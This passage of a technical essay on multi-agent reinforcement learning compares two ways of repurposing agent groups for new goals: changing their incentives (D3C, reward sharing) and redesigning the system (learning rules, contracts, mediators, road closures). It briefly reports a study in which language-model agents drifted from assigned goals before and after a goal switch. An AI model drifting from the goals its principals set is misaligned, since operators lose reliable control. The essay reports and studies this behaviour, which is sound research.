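| 2 and 2 | 0 | 65 and 65 | – | 65 | 0 | 260 | 2 |

Three of the four goals require little that is new. Total commute time and the combined goal have the same best outcome, with two drivers on each outer route. Inequality is already zero at the old 80-minute equilibrium, so a designer who cared only about inequality would not need to change anything.

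The emissions goal does require a different split of drivers. Emissions are zero only with one driver on each outer route and two on the shortcut, which makes the mean trip 67.5 minutes. Under the original incentives this split is not an equilibrium, because either outer driver could cut a 75-minute trip to 70 minutes by joining the shortcut. By the price formula for outside payments, keeping the drivers in this split would cost the equivalent of 5 minutes for each outer driver, or 10 minutes a day in total. Keeping them at the 65-minute split would cost the equivalent of 60 minutes a day, because each of the four could save 15 minutes by taking the empty shortcut.

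Under the old incentives, all four drivers take the shortcut. Two have to leave it to meet the emissions goal, and all four then have shorter trips than before. Kwon and colleagues write that lower emissions require more drivers on the shortcut, which may lengthen individual trips. That is right if the drivers start from the 65-minute split, but from their actual starting point, the emissions goal conflicts with their interests less than it seems to.

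It is also easy to reach by having drivers share their losses. Suppose each driver keeps a share s of its own loss and splits the rest equally among the other three. When all four are on the shortcut, a driver who leaves adds 5 minutes to its own trip and saves each of the others 10. It will leave if 5s < 10(1 − s), which is true when s is below 2/3. At the 65-minute split, a driver who takes the shortcut saves 15 minutes and delays two others by 10 each. It will stay away only if 15s < 20(1 − s)/3, which is true when s is below 4/13, or about 31%.

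If each driver keeps between 31% and 67% of its own loss, the zero-emission pattern is the only stable one in which drivers don't randomise their choices. A search that starts with selfish drivers and gradually makes them share more will therefore reach zero emissions before it reaches the shortest average trip. The pattern doesn't determine which driver goes where, but that doesn't matter to an operator who wants low emissions.

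This depends on where the trees are. If the only four trees stood on the route through A, zero emissions would require all four drivers to take that route, which would take each of them 85 minutes. A driver that switched to the shortcut would save 35 minutes and delay nobody, so it would switch unless it bore none of its own loss. Sharing fails here for the same reason it could not clear the hill road in the ten-car example.

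### What happened in the traffic runs

Kwon and colleagues trained the drivers on each goal with ten random seeds and no penalty for changing the incentives. Drivers trained on inequality, emissions or the combined goal did best on the goal they had trained on, but drivers trained on the combined goal had shorter commutes than those trained on commute time alone.

Their explanation is that the inequality term acts as a regulariser, an extra term that makes the search easier. The table suggests how this works. When only one driver is left on the shortcut, moving that driver to the emptier outer route cuts total commute time by just 5 minutes, from 265 to 260. The combined goal improves by 40, which gives the search a much clearer signal to make this last move.

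At the other end of the table, the inequality term has the opposite effect. The first driver to leave the crowded shortcut cuts total commute time by 25 minutes but improves the combined goal by only 2.5, because leaving makes the trips unequal. The drivers learn probabilities instead of fixed routes, so these figures only roughly describe what they experienced. Gemp and colleagues started their drivers from random strategies, and the inequality term would help most if Kwon and colleagues did the same. An operator who gives a running system a new goal starts from the crowded shortcut, where adding the term could slow the search.

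Kwon and colleagues found that D3C minimised inequality and emissions but made the drivers' trips longer. Minimising emissions can add as little as 2.5 minutes per driver on average, compared with the 65-minute split. Minimising inequality can add much more, because four equal trips of 80 minutes count as perfectly fair.

The fairness measure also uses each driver's *expected* trip, so drivers who all randomise in the same way count as perfectly equal even if one has a much longer trip that day. For example, if each driver takes the shortcut half the time and each outer route a quarter of the time, inequality is zero, but the drivers split into the zero-emission pattern on only about 19% of days, and emissions average about 1. Drivers who keep fixed roles can have zero emissions every day, but two of them always take 75 minutes while the others take 60. To get both fairness and zero emissions,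 the drivers would have to coordinate to take turns.

### Apples for everyone who doesn't clean

Taking turns is also the main problem in Clean Up, the seven-agent orchard game that Willis and colleagues used to measure self-interest. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop growing past a certain level of dirt. Agents get rewards only for eating apples, so each does better if the others clean the river.

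One known solution is to make the agents "prosocial" by giving each of them the group's total reward. Two or three agents then clean all the time while the others eat, which produces a good harvest but leaves the cleaners with no apples. Kwon and colleagues tested whether a different goal would lead to a fairer arrangement. They trained D3C agents on welfare, on equity (the inequality measure with its sign reversed) and on the sum of the two. They compared these with prosocial agents and with independent agents, which each receive only their own reward. They ran each version three times.

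For a given harvest, the combined goal favours taking turns at cleaning over having permanent cleaners. If k of the seven agents only clean and the others divide a harvest of H apples equally, welfare plus equity is H(1 − 2k/7). This score is 43% of the harvest with two permanent cleaners and 14% with three. If the agents take turns and all eat the same amount, the score is the full H. Equity alone is at its maximum even when nobody has any apples.

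Welfare alone can be just as unsatisfactory a goal. Gemp and colleagues give a two-agent example in which agent 1 can lose x² to spare agent 2 a loss of 1.1x². The total loss falls as x grows, so a designer who cares only about the total would let agent 1 lose without limit. D3C stopped after agent 1 had lost about 1.08 and agent 2 had gained about 1.16. Adding the inequality term would make x = 0 the best choice, because the gap between the agents grows much faster than the total loss falls.

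In the Clean Up runs, agents trained on welfare plus equity harvested nearly as much as the prosocial agents and divided the harvest much more equally. Agents trained on welfare alone or equity alone divided it even more equally, but they harvested little. The independent agents also harvested little.

This result is weaker than the one for traffic, because training on a goal was not clearly the best way to achieve it for any of the three. Among the D3C agents, those trained on the combined goal, not those trained on welfare, had the best harvests. The independent agents, whose incentives were unchanged, were among the most equal. On the combined measure, agents trained on equity alone did about as well as agents trained on the combination, because their greater equality made up for having fewer apples.

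The poor harvest from the welfare goal is hard to explain, since D3C was designed for welfare and had worked in an earlier version of the game. In that version, Gemp and colleagues trained five agents ten times, and D3C raised both the total and the individual rewards above those of selfish learners. The D3C agents took turns cleaning and all earned something, whereas with a fully shared reward, two agents always cleaned while three ate.

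So agents can learn to take turns without a fairness term. This may be because a cleaner whose reward is fully shared gets the same reward whoever eats, so it has no incentive to stop cleaning. An agent that keeps part of its own reward does have an incentive to go and eat, and another agent then has to clean. But this doesn't explain why welfare alone failed with seven agents. The two experiments differ in group size, learning algorithm and the signal agents use to judge their weights, and any of these differences could explain the failure.

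### Partners the agents had never met

Agents that work well together may have learned to rely on each other's habits. This matters for a fleet that has to share the road with people or another company's cars. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to test for it. Melting Pot is a collection of more than 50 simulated worlds, including Clean Up, with over 250 test scenarios. In each scenario, trained agents share a familiar world with bots they have never met, without retraining. The score is the average reward of the trained agents only.

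*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes the bots for Clean Up. In one scenario, the bots mainly clean. In another, four trained agents meet three bots that only eat. Some bots alternate between cleaning and eating, for example by cleaning for the first 250 steps, so a visiting agent does best to do whichever of the two tasks the bots aren't doing. Others clean only if the trained agents do. If those bots stop, two trained agents must go to the river together to get them to start again.

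Kwon and colleagues found that agents trained on welfare plus equity had the highest mean score across the scenarios. They suspect this is because these agents had learned to take turns.

The way Melting Pot selects agents makes this plausible. In their benchmark, Agapiou and colleagues fill each place by drawing at random from the trained agents, and the same agent can fill several places. Suppose two of seven prosocial agents always clean and the others always eat. If four places are filled this way and the other three go to bots that only eat, there is a 26% chance that nobody cleans and a 42% chance that only one place goes to a cleaner. One cleaner usually can't keep the apples growing quickly, so a fixed division of labour would fail about two thirds of the time, while agents that can do both jobs would have a chance to adapt. A permanent cleaner would also do worse when it joins a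 group of cleaning bots, since it would go on cleaning when it could be eating.

The best agents even beat the "exploiters," which Kwon and colleagues had trained directly on the test scenarios. The researchers had included the exploiters as an upper bound but warned that the training might stop short of the best policy, as it evidently did. One possible cause is that several exploiters in the same scenario face the original dilemma among themselves. If each learns from its own reward, each will leave the cleaning to the others.

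Without a true upper bound, the test can rank the agents but can't show how close any of them came to the best possible score. It is also slightly unclear what the mean covers, because the text mentions six scenarios and the table lists seven.

A high score doesn't always mean that the agents cooperated, either. An agent placed among the cleaning bots scores well by eating and leaving the cleaning to them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the bots' reward too, to indicate how the trained agents might affect people. Kwon and colleagues report only the trained agents' reward. An operator whose new goal is to protect others, for example by reducing delays for human drivers, would need both measurements.

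### How much weight the results can bear

The result on unfamiliar partners is the most surprising one in the paper, and it rests on three training runs per goal. Agapiou and colleagues also used three for their benchmark, where each agent trained for a billion steps, so the small number is probably due to the computation each run takes. But even if the three D3C goals and two baselines were all equally good, the combined goal would come first a fifth of the time by chance. Kwon and colleagues make a suitably modest claim in their abstract, that training on a changed goal can improve generalisation on the original one "in at least one case".

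The work appeared at workshops in 2023, where review is usually lighter than at a main conference, and it does not seem to have been independently replicated. *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives* (2024) criticises methods that learn reward weights, including D3C and its extension to new goals, because they are hard to interpret and have little theory about when individual and collective objectives align. This criticism seems too harsh for the two-player dilemma, where a formula gives the weights for each reachable target, but it is fair for Clean Up, where no theory predicted that welfare alone would fail or that adding equity would help.

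A larger concern is that the new goals were close to the old ones. All the Clean Up goals are functions of the agents' own rewards. In traffic, only the emissions goal depends on anything besides the drivers' losses, and the trees happen to be along the routes drivers take under moderate sharing. Kwon and colleagues suggest that future work should try goals that depend on what the agents observe or do. In Clean Up, one such goal might be to leave a quarter of the apples on the trees. That would be a much harder test because no agent gains by leaving an apple uneaten once the harvest is secure.

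The trials also didn't test switching agents from an old goal to a new one, so they are evidence that D3C can *train* agents for goals other than welfare, but not that an operator can repurpose agents that already have other habits.

### Trials that change the goal after training

More recent experiments do change the goal partway through, though mostly for one agent at a time. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), a simulated robot learned to run forwards for a million steps, and then the researchers rewarded it for running backwards. They compared eight ordinary runs with eight that used reward inflation, a method that may help a neural network stay able to learn. The reward inflation runs recovered faster during the first 200,000 steps after the switch, but the two groups performed similarly later. The overall difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). Because both groups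 had trained on the old goal, the comparison doesn't show whether an untrained robot would have learned to run backwards sooner.

Kwon and colleagues could have used the design in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The researchers trained simulated humanoids on one of eight tasks for a million steps, then continued training them on another for 500,000, with ten runs for each of the 56 ordered pairs of tasks. Two of the tasks share a reward and differ only in terrain, so 54 pairs involve a real change of goal. But the first stage of training already exposed the agents to the other tasks' rewards, so the method suits an operator who knows in advance which goals may come up.

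With more than one agent, the results are mixed. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025), an evader tries to reach a goal square while a pursuer tries to stop it. After training both players, the researchers moved the goal by one, four or five squares and trained them again. One method for reusing old knowledge did worse when the new task differed greatly from the original. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that explore before they have any task. Depending on the exploration objective, this helped them learn a later task faster, made little difference or did harm. Disjoint exploration objectives caused the harm, but the comparison used only four runs.

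Other trials change the goal without changing any rewards. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), a prompt tells a language-model agent to minimise emissions until it passes a threshold, then maximise profit. Most models failed to follow this perfectly and often drifted from the current goal both before and after the switch, although the newer ones consistently recognised when the goal had changed. *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) trains a separate selfish policy for each objective. The policies bid for control, and the highest bidder chooses the next action, so the system can keep working as objectives appear and disappear. In two Atari games and a path-planning task, this did substantially better than a single policy for all objectives.

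The trial closest in scale to the operator's problem involves a city's traffic signals. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, Zhao and Li (2026) study nearly 200 signal controllers whose objective changes after deployment, for example between peak and off-peak hours. Each controller keeps a library of policies and a record of what each policy tends to produce, such as throughput and delay. When the objective changes, the controller can use this record to calculate the value of its old policies under the new weights without retraining.

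For a single agent, this method guarantees a result at least as good as the best policy in the library. Zhao and Li prove that the guarantee fails when several agents each make their own selection, and that the result can be worse than every policy in the library. For example, suppose the drivers in the four-driver network have stored two joint policies, the 65-minute split and the zero-emission pattern. According to each driver's records, the shortcut takes 50 minutes, the shortest time in the library, if the others keep to the split. Each driver relies on the others' old behaviour, so all four choose the shortcut and take 80 minutes.

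The team avoids this if it switches together to one stored joint policy, but then different controllers can't have different goals. Zhao and Li add a small trained component that coordinates the selections. In their tests, this did at least as well as either simpler method and matched policies retrained for each new objective. But all the training happens beforehand, on the range of objectives the operator expects, and the method changes how the agents choose among their policies instead of what they are rewarded for.

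The four-driver network would be an easy place to test how a trained group responds to new incentives. Suppose the drivers have learned the 65-minute split by sharing their losses equally. The operator now wants zero emissions and lets each driver keep half of its own loss, which gives every driver a reason to take the shortcut. If all four move at once, emissions stay at 2 and every trip takes 80 minutes. Every driver then has a reason to leave the shortcut, and if all four leave together, they could end up back at the split. Drivers who adjust slowly or at different times should find the pattern in between, but only a trial that starts from the old behaviour would show how often they do.

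## Choosing between new incentives and a redesign

When new incentives fail, a designer can change how the agents learn, what they are allowed to do, or which agents are in the system. These changes fix different failures, so the designer needs to know which check failed before choosing one. A better learning rule won't help if the target isn't an equilibrium, and closing a road won't help if cars could reach the target but their route choices keep cycling around it.

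### Changing how the agents learn

When two players have losses x_1 x_2 and −x_1 x_2, no budget-balanced sharing matrix stops them from circling their equilibrium, but a small change in the learning rule does.

In the extragradient method, each player works out where both would be after an ordinary step and measures its slope there. It then returns to its old position and takes the real step using that slope. Korpelevich proposed the method in 1976, according to *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019). With step size η, the players move to

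- x_1 − η(x_2 + ηx_1)
- x_2 + η(x_1 − ηx_2)

and their squared distance from the target becomes (1 − η² + η⁴)(x_1² + x_2²). This is smaller than before whenever η is below 1, as Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, show for the same game.

For example, suppose the players start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1. An ordinary step would take them to (1, 0.1). There, player 1's slope is 0.1 and player 2's is −1, so the real step, which uses those slopes but starts from (1, 0), takes them to (0.99, 0.1), slightly closer to the target. After 1,000 steps they are at 0.7% of their starting distance, whereas gradient descent would have moved them steadily away from the target.

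The extragradient method needs two slope calculations per step, and the players have to look ahead together. An optimistic step replaces the look-ahead with memory. Each player moves by twice its current slope minus its previous one:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) − 2η · (slope at t) + η · (slope at t − 1)

This takes one slope calculation per step, and with η = 0.1 it brings the players to about 0.6% of their starting distance from the target after 1,000 steps. Each player needs only its own slopes, but both have to use the new rule. If player 1 switches and player 2 stays with gradient descent, they keep circling and drift outwards by about 5% over 1,000 steps. An operator who controls only one of two competing fleets could stop most of the drift by switching that fleet to the new rule, but could not bring the fleets to the target.

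Having the players take turns is an even simpler change. Gidel and colleagues prove that the players then stay within a fixed distance of the target without reaching it, but their average position converges to it.

Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods for a Whole Spectrum* that the extragradient and optimistic methods both converge at an exponential rate in games like this one, where gradient descent fails. The result may be different outside zero-sum games. De Montbrun and Renault (2022) show in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games* that, in a class of games, optimistic players either converge to an equilibrium or both get payoffs that grow without limit, which would suit the players but not a designer who wanted them at the equilibrium.

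Noise also weakens the guarantees. If the players can only estimate their slopes, Gidel and colleagues' bounds apply to the average position, and a fixed step size leaves an error that grows with the step size and the noise. Neural networks usually don't meet the assumptions, but the method can still help. Gidel and colleagues tested it on pairs of networks in which one produces fake images and the other is trained to detect them. With averaging, the look-ahead method scored 8.47 on a standard measure of image quality, compared with 8.01 for the better of two ordinary methods, over five runs each.

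### Mixing the group's slope into each agent's step

Altruistic gradient adjustment, or AgA, changes the learning rule for a different reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, designed it for agents that settle on a selfish outcome that is bad for the group. Instead of following the slopes of their own losses downhill, the agents follow

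ξ_c + λ(ξ + H_c ξ_c).

Here ξ_c lists the slopes of the collective loss with respect to each agent's parameters, and ξ lists the slopes of the agents' own losses. H_c is the matrix of the collective loss's second derivatives, so H_c ξ_c is the direction in which the collective slope gets steeper fastest. The designer sets the size of λ, and the algorithm sets its sign at every step.

The first two terms of AgA's update are close to an incentive change, because an agent would follow the same slopes if its reward were a weighted sum of its own and the group's. Only H_c ξ_c and the changing sign go beyond that. AgA can't help the circling players, because their losses always add up to zero, which makes the collective slope zero everywhere.

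Li and colleagues prove that, near a point where the collective slope is zero, an adjustment with the right sign turns the agents' step towards the point if it is stable and away from it if it is unstable. This doesn't guarantee that the agents reach the point, or that any agent's own loss falls. The proof also covers only very small values of λ, while the larger experiments use λ = 100.

The dilemma in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1 shows why the sign of λ matters. Suppose both players start at 0 with λ = 100 and take very small steps. If λ stays positive, they stop at about 0.44, where the total loss is 1.012. If the algorithm chooses the sign, λ turns negative near 0.44 and the players continue to the optimum at 1/2. They then step back and forth across the optimum unless their steps shrink, because each player's own slope still pulls its number down.

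#### Tests against changed rewards

The AgA experiments are among the few that compare a new learning rule with new rewards on the same task. The SL baseline adds a multiple of the group's welfare to each agent's reward, as in Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level. In a two-player public goods game with a maximum total reward of 3, AgA averaged 2.90 over 50 runs of at most 100 learning steps, compared with 2.81 for players who followed the collective loss alone, 2.68 for SL and 2.32 for selfish players. Players who follow the collective loss should also reach full contributions given enough time, so part of AgA's advantage is probably that it learns faster.

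In Clean Up with five agents, AgA averaged a total reward of 105.15, about 56% more than SL, which came second. In a StarCraft battle where each of ten units got rewards for its own damage and survival, AgA beat the game's built-in opponent 92.64% of the time, well ahead of SL.

The results for Clean Up come from only three training runs. AgA's collective loss there also included a term for equality, so AgA may have gained from a better objective as well as from its learning rule. Li and colleagues did not test AgA against D3C or its extension by Kwon and colleagues.

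AgA did less well in a later test. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) tests it in versions of Clean Up and the apple-harvesting game with four agents, two of which always start in a better position. AgA struggled to learn in Clean Up. In the harvesting game it did better than agents that relied mainly on their own rewards, but worse than the paper's own method, FCGrad. The group size, starting positions and training set-up all differed from those Li and colleagues used, so it is hard to tell which difference caused AgA's weaker results.

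FCGrad compares the gradient of an agent's own return with the gradient of the group's average return. If they conflict, the agent follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, minus the part that would harm the other. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and rises as their earnings become more unequal.

| Method | What it changes | Clean Up | Harvest |
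|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Rewards | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Collective reward for everyone | Rewards | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| AgA | Learning rule | 0.331 | 0.123 |
| FCGrad | Learning rule | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In the harvesting game, changing the rewards gave the most equal result, but the agents trained on them performed poorly. In Clean Up, agents trained with FCGrad had an average return comparable to that of agents trained on the collective reward, and their returns were much more equal.

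Kim and Sycara prove that small FCGrad steps never lower the agent's own return or the group's. But the proof assumes that the other agents don't change, and an agent can satisfy the guarantee by not changing either. In the dilemma, each player has only one number to change. When that number is between 0 and 1/2, any small change that raises the player's own return lowers the group's, and vice versa, so the player stops where it is.

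### Changing the rules of the game

If agents keep following their own incentives, no learning rule can hold them at a target that isn't an equilibrium. If no permitted incentive makes the target an equilibrium, the designer has to change what the agents can do or agree to.

#### Binding contracts

A contract adds a stage before the game begins. One agent proposes transfers of reward that depend on what everyone does, and the transfers become binding if the others accept. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of *Get It in Writing*, develops this approach.

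Contracts are budget-balanced, but they can reach targets that sharing can't, because a transfer can depend on a particular action. In the dilemma, for example, a contract can reach the target (0.2, 0.7) if player 1 pays player 2 a fixed 0.5 and either player must pay the other 1 for not playing its part. Breaking the contract saves a player at most 0.49, less than the penalty of 1, so each plays its part whatever the other does. Each then loses 0.63, compared with 1 without a contract, so both have a reason to sign.

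If the players could write any contract, though, they would choose a different one. Haupt and colleagues prove that if the agents can observe everything and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises total reward. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each agent's plan is its best response from every point in the game onwards.) So in the dilemma, the players would agree on (1/2, 1/2). A designer with a goal other than maximising total reward would have to restrict which contracts the agents can sign, and the agents would still have to gain from signing. The ten cars have no reason to agree to the all-bypass target, because their trips take 20 minutes either way.

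The proposing agent can keep almost all the gain. Player 1 could propose (1/2, 1/2) with a payment of just under 1/2 from player 2. Player 2 would accept because it would lose slightly less than 1, and player 1 would lose almost nothing. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) addresses this by having a separate principal learn one simple contract for all the agents. In the paper's simulated dilemma, the contract equalised the agents' outcomes without lowering overall performance.

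An earlier version, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), compares contracts with voluntary gifts, selfish training and a single controller for all the agents. This is close to a direct comparison between incentives and a redesign, but the paper presents the results as bar charts without numerical values.

#### Mediators

A mediator makes decisions for the agents that delegate to it. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the mediator is a learning agent whose reward is the total reward of the agents that delegate to it. Every few steps, each agent decides whether to delegate or act independently.

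The older way to get agents to delegate to a mediator is to punish those that don't, which can harm everyone. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proposes a mediator that improves results for the agents that delegate without making any of them worse off. If the mediator's model of what the agents want is wrong, they can stop delegating, so performance falls back towards the level without a mediator.

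In the four-driver road network, the gentler approach loses some of the possible time savings. If all four drivers delegate, the mediator can move them from the shortcut to the outer routes and cut every trip from 80 minutes to 65. If one driver leaves and takes the shortcut, the mediator minimizes the total time for the other three by sending one along each outer route and one along the shortcut. The driver who left then takes 60 minutes, so a second driver has the same reason to leave. The system settles with two drivers delegating, who take 75 minutes each, and two on the shortcut, who take 60. A mediator that punished any refusal by sending everyone else to the shortcut would keep all four drivers at 65 minutes, but if one driver refused anyway, all four would take 80.

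The pattern in which two drivers delegate happens to be the one with zero emissions. An operator can't generally expect this, because the mediator works to shorten trips.

#### Removing an option

Closing a road works even if the drivers ignore every incentive. Removing an option also solves problems that taxes cannot, such as the hard equilibrium in which two robots are stuck on radio channel 2. If the operator disables that channel, the robots can use only channel 1.

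In the road network, closing the shortcut is much simpler than using D3C and gives the 65-minute trips that D3C came close to. But it fixes emissions at 2, whereas moderate reward sharing can reach zero.

For the ten cars, closing the hill road removes the need for outside payments worth 180 minutes a day. A high enough toll would also clear the road, but a driver with an emergency could still use it. If the operator has the right to charge a toll and drivers respond to it, a toll is usually better than a closure.

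### Retraining or replacing the agents

An agent may also fail because it can't do what the new goal requires, and this can look like a weak incentive. A Clean Up agent that has always eaten while others cleaned may never have learned to clean, and a car's software may not list the bypass as a route.

The operator can test whether an agent lacks a skill by making the rest of the problem easy. The operator fixes the other agents at their target behaviour and gives this agent a large, immediate reward for its own part. If a newly initialised copy learns the part but the old agent doesn't, the old training is interfering, and the operator should retrain the agent from scratch. If neither learns it, the agent needs new actions or better software.

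If an agent does its part when its actions are scripted but ignores the reward, training it longer on the same reward is unlikely to help. The operator can change the goal the agent puts first, such as a car's deadline, or train a language model on the points it ignored in a prompt. If neither is possible, the operator has to replace the agent.

### Comparing the costs

Tolls and road closures require no access to the agents' software. Contracts require someone to observe the relevant actions and enforce the transfers, while a mediator works only if the agents accept its decisions. An optimistic step is a small change to the code, but the operator has to make it in every agent. AgA requires more, because Li and colleagues train the agents centrally with shared rewards, and each update includes an extra calculation that takes compute proportional to the number of network weights.

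These differences matter most when other people own the agents. A city can toll every car, but it can't directly change how each manufacturer's software learns. It could require a new learning rule by law, but checking compliance would be much harder than checking who used a road.

Agents still have to learn new behaviour after their incentives change, so new incentives don't remove the need for retraining. In experiments by Willis and colleagues, each stage of increased sharing took 18 million training steps, while Li and colleagues trained Clean Up agents from scratch in 20 million. The games and algorithms differed, so these figures don't show which approach needs less training, but they give no evidence that relearning takes very little.

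Changing a car's reward can invalidate its earlier safety tests even if its software stays the same, because the car may take different risks to earn the new reward. Most of those tests still apply if the new reward affects only route choice and a separate program controls the brakes, but the operator has to repeat them if one network controls both. Removing a route may preserve more of the tested behaviour than changing the reward, because the car's policy on the remaining roads can stay the same, although those roads may become more crowded.

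No published trial seems to compare new incentives with a redesign on all three of results, computation and harm done during the change. Such a trial would start with agents trained for an old goal, then give one group new incentives and rebuild another.

### When to start with incentives

Kwon and colleagues argue for changing incentives because it lets designers search a smaller space and reuse earlier design work. Some evidence suggests that this can also work when agents have separate interests. In *Managing multiple agents by automatically adjusting incentives*, Akatsuka, Teramoto and Courville (2024) added a manager that rewarded self-interested agents for certain actions in a simulated supply chain. The raw reward rose by 22.2% and the agents' reward by 23.8%.

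The strongest practical reason to choose new incentives over a redesign is that an operator can test a toll on one car and remove it the next day. Incentives work best if the agents already respond to rewards, the target passes the equilibrium check and small mistakes during learning do little harm. They are also the natural choice if the goal will change often, since a toll is easier to adjust than a road layout. If other people own the agents, the operator may have no alternative.

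It makes more sense to start with a redesign if the operator owns all the software and the new goal is permanent. The old agents' skills may then matter less than having a simpler system that the operator can test as a whole. A redesign should also come first if a single failure would be serious. Suppose cars must never use the hill road while a school is opening. A toll might keep them away on 99% of mornings, and learning agents would probably try the road several times before they stopped. The operator could instead block the route in the cars' software, which would work from the first morning.

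Two other reasons to skip the incentive search are a failed linear test, at least for sharing, and an outside payment that would cost more than the new goal is worth. One failed search is not enough reason to rebuild a system.

| Failed check | Visible symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The linear test finds no matrix, or every search stops at the same error with some weights near zero | Allow money burning or payments for specific actions; otherwise remove an option |
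| Cost | Holding the target takes large payments every day | Use contracts or a mediator if the agents gain as a group; otherwise use a toll or closure |
| Response | Behaviour is the same on both sides of the calculated threshold | Check that the reward reaches the agent, then change its goal or replace it |
| Response, missing skill | The agent fails even with fixed partners and a large reward | Restart its learning, add the missing action or replace it |
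| Learning, circling | Average behaviour is near the target but daily behaviour is not | Use an optimistic or extragradient step |
| Learning, old habits | Agents stay with the old behaviour although the target is an equilibrium | Pay temporarily for switching, or restart the learning |
| Search | Runs end with different errors, or miss targets known to be reachable | Fix the weights by calculation, or use another search method |
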